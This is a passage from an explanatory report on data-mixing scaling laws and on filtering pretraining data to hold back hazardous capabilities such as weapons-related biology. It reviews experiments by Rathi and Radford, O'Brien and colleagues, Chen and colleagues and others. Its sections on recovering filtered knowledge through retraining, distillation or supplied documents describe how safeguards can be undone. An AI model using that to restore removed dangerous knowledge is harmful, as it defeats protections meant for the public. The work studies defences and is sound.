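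L_i = c_i + k_i·exp(t_i1·r_1 + t_i2·r_2 + … + t_in·r_n)

L_i is the loss on domain i, for example mathematics, and r_j is the share of domain j in the training text. The constant t_ij describes how text from domain j affects the loss on domain i. It is negative if the text helps and positive if the text takes the place of more useful text. The constant c_i sets the floor of the curve, and k_i sets its height. Because the curve is exponential, each equal increase in a helpful domain's share lowers the loss by less than the one before.

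To fit the law, researchers choose a range of mixtures, train a small model on each, and measure every model's loss on held-out text from every domain. They then look for the constants that best reproduce those losses. With 17 domains, the exponential law has 323 constants, most of which describe the effect of one domain on another. Ye and colleagues also repeat the procedure at several model sizes and use an ordinary scaling law to extend the results to a larger model. *Chameleon* (2025), which presents a method that needs less compute, reports that the original procedure uses four model sizes and 20 mixtures.

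Once developers have fitted the law, they can search for the best mixture without training more models. They set a target by giving each domain a weight, w_i, and a computer finds the shares that add up to 1 and minimise the weighted sum of the predicted losses.

In an invented example with only two domains, r is the share of mathematics and the rest is general text. The fitted laws are:

Mathematics loss = 1.2 + 0.8e^(−3r)

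General loss = 1.8 + 0.2e^(1.2r)

| Share of mathematics | Mathematics loss | General loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.79 | 2.03 |
| 40% | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| 70% | 1.30 | 2.26 |

Raising the share from 10% to 40% cuts the mathematics loss by about 0.35 and raises the general loss by about 0.10. The trade-off is much worse from 40% to 70%, where the mathematics loss falls by 0.14 and the general loss rises by the same amount.

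The best share depends on the target. If w is the weight on mathematics and 1 − w the weight on general text, setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero gives:

r = ln(10w/(1 − w))/4.2

The best mixture is 55% mathematics when the weights are equal, 22% when mathematics has a weight of 0.2, and 2.5% when it has a weight of 0.1. Instead of using weights, a developer could set a limit on the general loss. If the limit is 2.10, the share of mathematics can be as high as 34%, which gives a mathematics loss of 1.49.

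The accuracy of these calculations depends on the fitted constants. Dai and Zheng tested several laws on 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. On mixtures left out of the fit, the exponential law's predictions were off by 7.0% on average, and those of a rival law by 2.2%. Their average absolute errors were closer, at 0.059 and 0.052, which suggests that the exponential law did worst on domains where the loss is low. Both absolute errors are more than half of the 0.10 rise in general loss in the example.

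*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found a related problem in methods that choose mixtures automatically. Each method relies on an assumed law relating data shares to losses, and existing methods set the constants of their laws inaccurately, which made their results inconsistent. The paper's own method repeatedly re-estimates the constants during training and adjusts the shares to match. This makes it harder to decide on a mixture in advance, but it avoids using constants from a much shorter run.

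Changing the data mixture can make a model better in some domains and worse in others. *Chameleon* trained a 684-million-parameter model on the mixture that Ye and colleagues had recommended. This model was better than *Chameleon*'s own on scientific papers and computer code, but worse on books and web text. Its perplexity on books (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 45.1, compared with 39.2 for *Chameleon*'s own model. Ye and colleagues had optimised their mixture for a different corpus, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

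### Why domains compete

Dai and Zheng explain the trade-off with an idealised model in which every domain consists of a huge number of small skills. Some skills, such as grammar and basic logic, are common and occur in all domains. Others are rare and belong to only one. A network can hold only a limited number of skills, and in training it learns the ones that reduce the average loss most. Raising the share of mathematics in the training text makes every rare mathematical skill more frequent, so the network learns more of them and fewer rare skills from other domains.

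Suppose two domains differ only in their shares of the training text, and the loss from unlearned skills in each domain is inversely proportional to the square root of the model capacity it gets. With equal shares, each domain takes half the capacity. If the shares change to 80% and 20%, the theory predicts that the favoured domain takes 72% of the capacity. Its loss from unlearned skills would fall by 16%, while the other domain's would rise by 33%.

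Competition for room is only part of the theory. Even when a network has room for a skill, it learns the skill badly from a handful of examples. Dai and Zheng therefore add a second term:

L_i = E_i + c_i/x_i^(b_i) + A_i/(D·h_i)^(a_i)

Here x_i is the capacity that domain i gets, h_i is its share of the training text, D is the total number of tokens, and the other letters are constants. The last term shrinks as the model sees more text from the domain, and it shifts the best training mixture towards domains that are harder to learn. Without it, the best mixture would always match the target weights, so a developer who cared equally about two domains would train on equal amounts of both.

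The full theory needs 85 constants for 17 domains, and its error of 1.5% was the lowest in the test on 64 models. If it is roughly right, developers can use the mixture to favour specialised skills but have little control over common skills, which models learn from every domain. However, the theory predicts only losses on the domains in the training data, and Dai and Zheng leave benchmark tasks to future work.

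### Mixtures designed for one task

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, set out to predict which training data would help with particular benchmarks. They started with 52 public models of 70 million to 20 billion parameters whose training data is documented, and divided the data into eight domains. Their law for each benchmark multiplies the data term of the standard loss law by a factor for every domain:

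L = L∞ + A/N^α + (B/D^β)·∏(u_k·D)^(−γ_k·u_k)

L∞ is the lowest reachable loss and u_k is domain k's share of the training text. A positive γ_k means text from domain k makes benchmark loss fall faster than average as the data grows. For HumanEval, the programming benchmark, the fitted γ_k was +1.34 for mathematics, +0.47 for code and −0.90 for books. On models left out of the fit, this law explained 92% of the variation in HumanEval loss, compared with 41% for a law that does not account for the data's composition.

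These values are correlations among models that different developers happened to train. Mathematics made up at most a few percent of any model's data, and nearly all the variation in the mixtures was along two directions, one of which was mainly the share of code. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore tested their estimates by training new models. For each of three benchmarks, they built one mixture that the law predicts will be nearly the best and one that it predicts will be nearly the worst. Each mixture takes 50% of its data from one domain, 40% from another and 2% from each of the remaining five.

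For HumanEval, the predicted best mixture was 50% mathematics and 40% code. For GSM8K, it was 50% mathematics and 40% encyclopedia text, and for IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, it was 50% code and 40% mathematics. Books had the largest share in all three predicted worst mixtures. The table gives the loss on correct answers in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

| Target task | Model size | Equal shares | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
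|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 30 million | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst one every time. If the law were also accurate between these extremes, the mixture with equal shares would always come second, but it did so in only three of the six comparisons. It beat the predicted best mixture on IFEval at 30 million parameters and lost to the predicted worst one on GSM8K at 150 million. The HumanEval results are much more convincing, with large gaps in the predicted order at both sizes.

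The mixtures for HumanEval and IFEval contain almost the same text, so they would do little to raise either coding or instruction following without the other. The mixtures for HumanEval and GSM8K differ more. Encyclopedia text makes up 40% of the best mixture for GSM8K and 40% of the worst one for HumanEval, which suggests that a developer could favour grade-school mathematics over programming, or the reverse. These are predictions, because Hamidieh and colleagues report each specialised mixture's loss only on its own target.

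It is also uncertain how much the lower losses would improve scores. Among the 52 models, the correlation between loss and score was −0.54 on HumanEval and −0.72 on IFEval, where −1 would mean that lower loss always goes with a higher score. More than half of the models solved no HumanEval problems. Hamidieh and colleagues used loss because the scores contained too little information to fit a law. Their 30- and 150-million-parameter models are too small to write useful programs, whatever their training data.

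A separate comparison suggests that the advantage from training on code would grow with scale. For models trained on a corpus that included code, the HumanEval loss fell towards its floor with an exponent of 0.45. For models trained on the same corpus without the code, the exponent was 0.18. At those rates, ten times as much data would remove 65% of the loss above the floor in the first case and 34% in the second. Model size and data grew together, so the exponents reflect both, and no model had more than a billion parameters.

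### A test with benchmark scores

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026) applied the method to a much larger model and measured its actual scores. All the models were mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The models used for fitting had up to 7 billion parameters, with 150 million active, and the target model had 55 billion, with 1.2 billion active.

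The team first trained each model on the compute-optimal number of tokens, then varied the data mixture only during a final stage of 20 billion tokens. Developers often save their best data for this stage because it strongly affects skills such as mathematics and coding. At each model size, the team tried a reference mixture of English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge-rich text such as textbooks, plus ten variants that each raised or lowered one domain's share by a fifth.

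Their law resembles the exponential one in purpose but makes the effect of the mixture depend on model size:

L(r, M) = C + Σ K_i/(η_i^(α_i)·M^(β_i))

M is model size, and η_i is the share of the text in hidden component i, which is inferred from the losses. Five components worked best. Since β_i differs between components, a larger model gains more on some than on others. A second formula then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the losses on more than 200 sets of text into a score on each benchmark.

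The team used the law to choose a mixture that maximises a weighted average of seven benchmark scores. The table compares the resulting model with models trained on mixtures from other methods. One of these methods, proposed by Shukor and colleagues, has two laws that include model size and uses whichever predicts better in validation.

| How the mixture was chosen | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | Weighted average of all seven |
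|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 57.3% | 65.2% | 32.5% | 35.4% | 49.6% |
| Best for a small model | 56.9% | 67.4% | 33.6% | 45.0% | 51.4% |
| Exponential law | 57.9% | 69.6% | 39.3% | 35.3% | 51.9% |
| Shukor and colleagues' method | 56.6% | 70.5% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 52.6% |
| Capacity-aware law | 57.7% | 69.3% | 37.2% | 45.1% | 53.2% |

Across the mixtures in the table, the highest and lowest scores differ by 7 points on MATH and almost 10 on HumanEval, but by barely more than 1 on MMLU. So changing the data late in pretraining can usefully improve mathematics or programming with little effect on broad knowledge. HumanEval has only 164 problems, which makes differences of a few points unreliable, but a gap of almost 10 points is probably not all noise.

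Li and colleagues also chose mixtures for specialised targets. For mathematics, they raised the weight on MATH from 15% to 30% of the average score and lowered most of the other weights. Their mixture again scored highest, with 49.7% against 49.4% for Shukor and colleagues' method and 47.9% for the exponential law. But applying the published mathematics weights to their balanced model's scores gives 50.4%, slightly more than the model trained on the mathematics mixture achieved.

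The same is true of all three rival methods for which Li and colleagues report both targets. For example, with Shukor and colleagues' method, the balanced model got 50.4% and the specialised one got 49.4%. With Li and colleagues' own method, the specialised model tied on the coding target and did slightly worse on the knowledge target. Some of these differences could be due to chance, and a target that still gives more than half its weight to other subjects doesn't require much specialisation. Still, the experiment is good evidence that mixing laws can be used to find a better mixture overall, but much weaker evidence that they can be used to improve a chosen ability.

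### Choosing between corpora with small runs

A developer often has to choose between whole corpora instead of adjusting the shares in a mixture. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well results from small models predict which corpus is better for a larger model. They trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models. They used 100 tokens per parameter throughout. The corpora included popular web collections, filtered versions of them, and versions of one collection without its code, mathematics or Reddit posts.

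Magnusson and colleagues measure decision accuracy, the share of all 300 pairs of corpora for which the small models correctly predict which corpus gives the better billion-parameter model. Guessing would be right half the time. Ranking the corpora by the average score of 150-million-parameter models was right about 80% of the time, and training a model of that size takes about 2% of the compute needed for a billion-parameter model. They also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes, mostly variants of the two-stage method. None gave better decisions for the same compute.

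Scaling laws are still useful despite that result. To choose between two corpora, a developer only needs to know which is better. Errors that affect both equally don't change that answer, while fitting a curve adds other errors. But a ranking doesn't show when a model will reach a threshold, so a developer who wants to know the order in which capabilities will arrive still needs the curve.

The compute needed for useful rankings varied greatly by task. Models with 100,000 times less compute than the target gave useful rankings on ARC-Easy. HellaSwag required far more compute, and rankings on BoolQ were little better than guessing until the runs used nearly as much compute as the target. At small scales, the probability of the correct answer was usually a better predictor than the share of questions answered correctly, as Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis would suggest. Decisions based on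 such measures were more than 80% accurate on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks with only 0.01% of the target's compute.

Some of the wrong decisions probably did little harm. Scores for the same corpus had a standard deviation of up to 2 points across seeds, so many pairs must have been practically tied. But steering requires a developer to be right about at least two abilities at once. If the small models have an 80% chance of ranking a pair of corpora correctly on a protective ability, and an independent 80% chance on a dangerous one, they get both right only 64% of the time.

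### How the best mixture changes with size

Many methods find the best data mixture for a small model and use it for a large one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) points out that this assumes mixtures rank about the same at every scale. The additive law, one of the laws Shukor and colleagues proposed, has this assumption built in. Its terms for model size and amount of data are separate from its term for the mixture, so the shares that minimise the loss at one size minimise it at every size.

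Dai and Zheng tested the assumption by fitting their theory to models with 200 million parameters and using it to choose two mixtures for a model with 700 million. One was the best mixture at the small size, and the other was the predicted best mixture for the large size. The second gave a lower loss, and did so again when they went from 122 million parameters to a billion with different data. In that test, it also matched a mixture from the additive law, although the additive law was fitted using results from billion-parameter models and their theory was fitted only to the smallest models.

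Li and colleagues found that as their models grew, the best share of knowledge-rich text rose and the best shares of mathematics and code fell. They also trained small, medium and large models on one mixture of mathematics and knowledge text. For mathematics, the improvement in loss from the small model to the large one was 2.4 times the improvement from small to medium. For knowledge, it was 4.3 times. A small model presumably can't store many facts, so extra knowledge text is partly wasted on it.

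The direction of an effect seems to carry over to larger models better than its strength. When Hamidieh and colleagues refitted their law using only models with at least a billion parameters, the 13 largest effects all kept their sign, but some became much weaker. In Li and colleagues' main test, the mixture chosen as best for a small model had an average score 1.8 points lower than the mixture chosen by the capacity-aware law, though the two methods also differ in ways unrelated to model size. Small experiments are a reasonable guide to which kind of text helps an ability, but a less reliable guide to the exact share to use.

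### Knowledge, code and the size of the model

Because model size affects knowledge and other skills differently, developers might be able to favour one of them by changing the balance between parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that the best balance was nearly the same for code as for web text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) re-examined the question in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, using tests of particular skills. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and measured the loss on correct answers in 19 sets of knowledge questions and programming tasks.

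At a given budget, the model with the lowest knowledge loss was larger, and trained on less text, than the model with the lowest code loss. The original mixture was 58% knowledge-rich text and 20% code, so the difference might have reflected the amount of text for each skill. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied both shares at the smallest budget, training 16 models on each mixture. Raising the share for either skill increased the best model size for that skill. At equal shares, the best model for knowledge still had more parameters than the best model for code. The researchers suspect that this is because code is easier to compress, while a model has to memorise facts one by one.

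This seems to conflict with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that model size hardly affects the relation between losses. Both results can be right if the effect is small. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model trained with 6 × 10^18 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter has a loss of about 3.0. Giving it 50% more parameters and correspondingly less data raises that loss by only about 0.02. Near the best balance of parameters and data, a developer can therefore change model size considerably with little effect on either skill.

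Changing the data had a much larger effect. With a high enough share of code in their training data, models with the smallest compute budget had a lower code loss than models with the next larger budget trained on the original mixture. The nine budgets span a factor of 500, so each is on average a little more than twice the one before. In the earlier invented example, a protective ability needed a 3.3-fold advantage in compute to overtake a dangerous one, so gains from data may be close to the size needed. But the highest share of code that Roberts and colleagues tried was over 80%, which leaves little room for other data. Their smallest budget is also only about a hundred-thousandth of Chinchilla's.

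Even an advantage in code as a whole would not reverse the order in that example, because finding flaws in software and writing attacks on it are both programming skills that draw on much of the same text. Training on more code would probably bring both abilities forward by similar amounts. None of these experiments involved separating two skills within one domain. The narrowest categories they compared were as broad as mathematics, code and encyclopedia text.

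## Removing training data to hold a capability back

Data-mixing laws help a developer decide how much of each kind of text to train on. To hold a capability back, the developer can leave out the text that teaches it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how the effect of removing such text changes as models grow. They removed medical text from the training data and tried to preserve the models' ability in biology, the most closely related subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous domain because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

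### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford counted symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, human physiology, virology and immunology as medicine. They left out non-medical genetics, psychiatry and public health, among other topics. The boundary mostly follows the topics in three sets of medical exam questions, which they later used as tests.

Most filters keep or discard whole documents. In the corpus of educational web pages used here, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% of documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. A document-level classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves many medical passages behind.

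To label individual tokens, Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one topic. They picked out 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then added neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the label covers a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" and not only its last word.

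Running this procedure on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a much cheaper classifier on those labels. The classifier uses two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, because a word like "virus" can be medical or about computing, depending on the words on either side. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are medical) with recall (the share of medical tokens that are flagged).

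They then filtered the corpus in two ways. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it, but the surrounding text becomes less coherent. They trained compute-optimal models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with each method, with document filtering, and with no filter.

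In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models, they varied how strict the classifiers were, filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical articles, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology articles than document filtering.

### How to calculate a compute slowdown

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford converted it into compute. They took the medical losses of the unfiltered models and related them to training compute with a power law:

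L = k·C^(−α)

Suppose that a filtered model trained with compute C_f has a medical loss of L_f. Solving the formula for compute gives the amount that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

C_b = (k/L_f)^(1/α)

The compute slowdown is C_f/C_b, though the paper's appendix inverts this fraction. In an invented example, α is 0.1, and a model trained with 10^20 FLOP has a medical loss of 2.0 without a filter and 3.2 with one. The filtered loss is 1.6 times as high, so the slowdown is 1.6^10, or about 110. Raising the filtered loss by about 3%, to 3.3, would raise the slowdown by more than a third, to about 150.

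For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. This is encouraging because an effect can fade with scale, as the gap between the humanities and science did in Held and colleagues' experiments.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. At 20 tokens per parameter, training the largest model took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, and a 7,000th of that would train an unfiltered model with only about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, and the largest used only about 890 times as much compute. The estimate therefore probably depends on extending the power law to models smaller than any in the series. It is safer to say that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered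 model a thirtieth of its size.

Filtering also lowered test scores. After instruction tuning, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The models also answered common health questions, and another AI model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct between a tenth and a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model's. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the filtered models interpreted "a cold" as a low temperature.

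Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other science or on non-scientific subjects. The filtered models were also very slightly worse at following general instructions, based on one training run of each kind. These results suggest high selectivity, but the unfiltered models were weak to begin with, and it is easier to reduce a model's score to chance when it starts only modestly above it. Rathi and Radford had chosen educational web pages because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests when trained on ordinary pages.

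### From slowdown to delay

If the compute that developers use for their largest models grows by a factor of g each year, a slowdown of s corresponds to a delay of:

t = ln(s)/ln(g)

With fivefold annual growth, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to about 5.5 years and a 30-fold slowdown to about 2.1 years. These figures depend heavily on the growth rate.

| Growth in training compute per year | Delay for a slowdown of 30 | Delay for a slowdown of 7,000 |
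|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.1 years | 8.1 years |
| 5-fold | 2.1 years | 5.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.5 years | 3.8 years |

Strictly, this figure is how far a filtered model lags behind the unfiltered trend. Catching up with today's unfiltered model would take longer if the slowdown kept growing with scale. For example, if the slowdown is 30-fold now and grows with the square root of compute, a filtered model would need 30², or 900, times as much compute to match today's unfiltered model. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would take 4.2 years.

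These delays are not forecasts, because the largest model in the study used about a 1,500th of Chinchilla's compute and nobody has measured the slowdown in models near the size of current ones. Rathi and Radford say the trend might even reverse, since a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

The slowdown is also measured by loss rather than test scores, and token filtering affects this loss directly. A model that was never trained to predict medical words may give them very low probabilities even if it has learned some of the facts. The compute needed to pass a medical exam might rise by much more or much less than the compute needed to reach a given loss.

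The conversion also assumes that the model doesn't acquire the removed knowledge later. It could do so in post-training, for instance through distillation from an unfiltered model. When Rathi and Radford retrained their models on medical articles, the filtered ones recovered the lost capability more slowly than models treated with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. But larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to recover.

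Users can also supply the missing documents themselves. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models trained without text related to biological threats. When the prompt contained a scientific abstract with the answer, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. The researchers point out that the model may add little here, since someone who can find the right document could read it themselves. That is less reassuring if the model can reason about the document better than the user can.

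A much weaker filter could still change which ability arrives first. In the invented example from the start, the dangerous ability needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the protective one 10^25. A filter that slowed only the dangerous ability would reverse their order with any slowdown above 3.3. A slowdown of 30 would raise the compute needed for the dangerous ability to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model would have only the protective ability over a ninefold range of compute. That would leave far more room for forecasting errors than the 1.5-fold range that came from cutting the compute needed for the protective ability to a fifth.

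### Filtering out knowledge related to weapons

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested larger models on a subject closer to the real concern. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which took nearly 60 times as much compute as Rathi and Radford's largest model. The test questions were the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark of weapons-related knowledge.

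Their strong filter removed any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the subject. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, it sent the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which let some of them back in.

The researchers adapted the WMDP questions because models can guess many of the answers. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the original test. They left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they don't show the model a list of options, and instead compare the probabilities it assigns to the text of each answer.

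| Filter | Documents removed (main stage, final stage) | WMDP, options listed | WMDP, options not listed | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

Both filters brought the score down to about chance when the questions had no listed options, but removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when options were listed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain some of the difference. The general scores barely changed with the strong filter. The average was higher with the weak filter, but almost all of the increase came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence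 that filtering makes models better.

Filtering also took little compute, less than 1% of what training needed, even in the version that used the classifier throughout. However, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models at only one size, so their results don't show whether the effect grows with scale, and they don't give a compute slowdown to compare with Rathi and Radford's.

The effect was smaller in a study at Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one with the filter and one without. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The study describes this as a 33% reduction because it measures accuracy relative to the 25% that guessing would score:

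(33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The drop is real, since each score has a margin of error of only 0.4 points, but the model kept two-thirds of its small advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues saw no significant decline on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores varied more, falling at some thresholds and rising at others. They describe the model's size only as "medium", so it is hard to place these figures on any trend.

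O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. On a set that included ordinary web pages, their word list caught 98% of the documents on the subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on the subject. Chen and colleagues instead chose a threshold at which scores on the harmless tests did not fall. These different filtering choices may partly explain why the results differ, though the studies also used different models, corpora and versions of the test.

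### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A filter has to classify each passage before training, and the model learns from every hazardous passage that the filter misses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained on all the text but tried to confine the model's knowledge of one subject to a small part of the network, then deleted that part. In their main experiment, they removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia.

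The researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

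Some biology appears in articles with other labels. Shilov and colleagues expected that, once the reserved parameters had specialised, text about the subject would mostly change those parameters even without a label. They found evidence for this in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish to be removed. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. That percentage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

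For the Wikipedia models, Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They report the percentage less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The table converts these percentages into compute slowdowns, so 95% less compute becomes a 20-fold slowdown.

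| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 20 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Strict filter | 25 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Confining biology to reserved parameters | 100 | 1.6 | 1.05 |

Both filters have a slowdown below 1 on general knowledge because other text replaced the removed articles, so the model saw more of that text. Dividing the slowdown for biology by the slowdown for related subjects gives a rough measure of selectivity, which is about 19 for the weak filter, 8 for the strict filter and 62 for the confinement method. By this measure, the strict filter is the worst choice, since it removes little more biology than the weak one but has a much larger slowdown on medicine and chemistry.

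The figure of 100 is very imprecise. Shilov and colleagues report a 99% reduction, which could be rounded from anything between 98.5% and 99.5%, so the slowdown could be anywhere from 67 to 200 times. The figure also lies outside the range of their unfiltered models, the largest of which used about 56 times as much compute as the smallest. The models were far too small for tests like WMDP, so the only evidence is their losses. Biology also made up nearly 4% of the training text, probably a much larger share than a dangerous subject would.

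The method produces two models from a single training run, so a developer could give trusted researchers the version with the reserved parameters intact and release the other to the public. In an early test, though, the complete model learned biology with a slowdown of nearly 7. Letting biology articles change more of the network reduced the slowdown considerably and still allowed strong removal of biology knowledge afterwards.

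### Where filters make mistakes

How well a filter works depends on how accurate its labels are. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, because it catches nearly all the unwanted text while a large model can still learn the other subjects from what is left. But stricter filters made the models worse at everything, and a developer would need more compute to make up for the loss.

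Testing the classifier beforehand may not reveal a problem. Chen and colleagues scored several classifiers on documents written by a language model, and the best was a large model prompted with a description of harmful content. When they added it as a second check on documents their trained classifier flagged, the filtered model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the test documents.

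A model can also learn from very little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) consider it difficult to remove every instance of harmful material from corpora as large as those used for leading models.

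When filtering starts also matters. Rathi and Radford found that, in models of up to 521 million parameters, starting to filter 40% of the way through pretraining was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability midway through a run has therefore lost much of the benefit of filtering, which is a reason to forecast the ability before training starts.

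O'Brien has separately cautioned that filtering alone is not enough for models that anyone can download, and that even aggressive filtering won't stay effective as models become more capable. In the 2025 experiments, a post-training safeguard that disrupts how the model processes dangerous topics made up for some of the filter's weaknesses, including its failure when the prompt supplies the answer. No combination the team tested withstood every attempt to restore the knowledge.

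### Knowledge, behaviour and shared skills

Filtering works less well against some kinds of unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour than models trained with it. They suggest that filtering can suppress knowledge of precise facts that appear in a small part of the corpus, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between assistance with weapons development and offensive language.

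The way a subject is removed from training data affects how well a model can be taught to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer all others. The token-filtered model declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Recognising that a subject is unfamiliar seems to be enough for this kind of refusal. The document-filtered model, however, refused harmless questions almost as often as health questions. The token-filtered models were also poor at telling branches of medicine apart, so a developer could not easily train them to discuss one branch and refuse another.

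All these experiments remove knowledge that has its own vocabulary, and their classifiers look for text about a subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that text about a subject is only a proxy for the text that produces the ability. An ability may depend on passages that never mention the subject, especially if it consists mainly of reasoning or planning. Removing facts about pathogens could leave a model without the details it needs, but careful experimental design has no comparable set of facts to remove, and text that teaches it is useful in every science.

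Coding is an even harder case, and Bengio and colleagues use it as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness. A developer could remove tutorials on attacking computer systems, but would have to keep most of the text that teaches a model both to repair software flaws and to exploit them. None of these experiments tested whether a filter can separate two abilities that overlap this much.

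## Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning and inference

Pretraining scaling laws can miss abilities that a model gains later, from reinforcement learning or from using more computation on each answer (inference). Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes charts that OpenAI published when it announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024. They showed accuracy on difficult mathematics rising with more computation for either reinforcement learning or inference.

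Developers who use reinforcement learning already choose which abilities to improve, because the model gets better at whatever the training tasks reward. To steer development with forecasts, they would have to predict both the gain on the chosen tasks and the effect on other abilities. So far, forecasts have been fairly accurate for the chosen tasks but unreliable for other abilities.

### A saturating curve for reinforcement learning

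In work done largely at Meta, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve to the results of reinforcement learning:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate on held-out problems after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B is the efficiency, which sets how steeply the curve climbs. At ten times the midpoint, a model has made 91% of its total gain if B is 1 and 98% if B is 1.7.

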